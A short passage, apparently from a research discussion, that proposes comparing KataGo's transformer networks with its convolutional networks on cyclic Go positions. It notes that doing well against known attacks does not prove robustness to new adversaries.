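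A good first step would be to compare KataGo's new transformers with its 28-block convolutional networks on the same cyclic positions. Both have had access to years of seeded games, so a large difference would suggest that the design matters. But good results on known positions wouldn't show that the transformers are safe from new attacks. The May 2024 network also did well against the attacks in its training, and a new adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat it.
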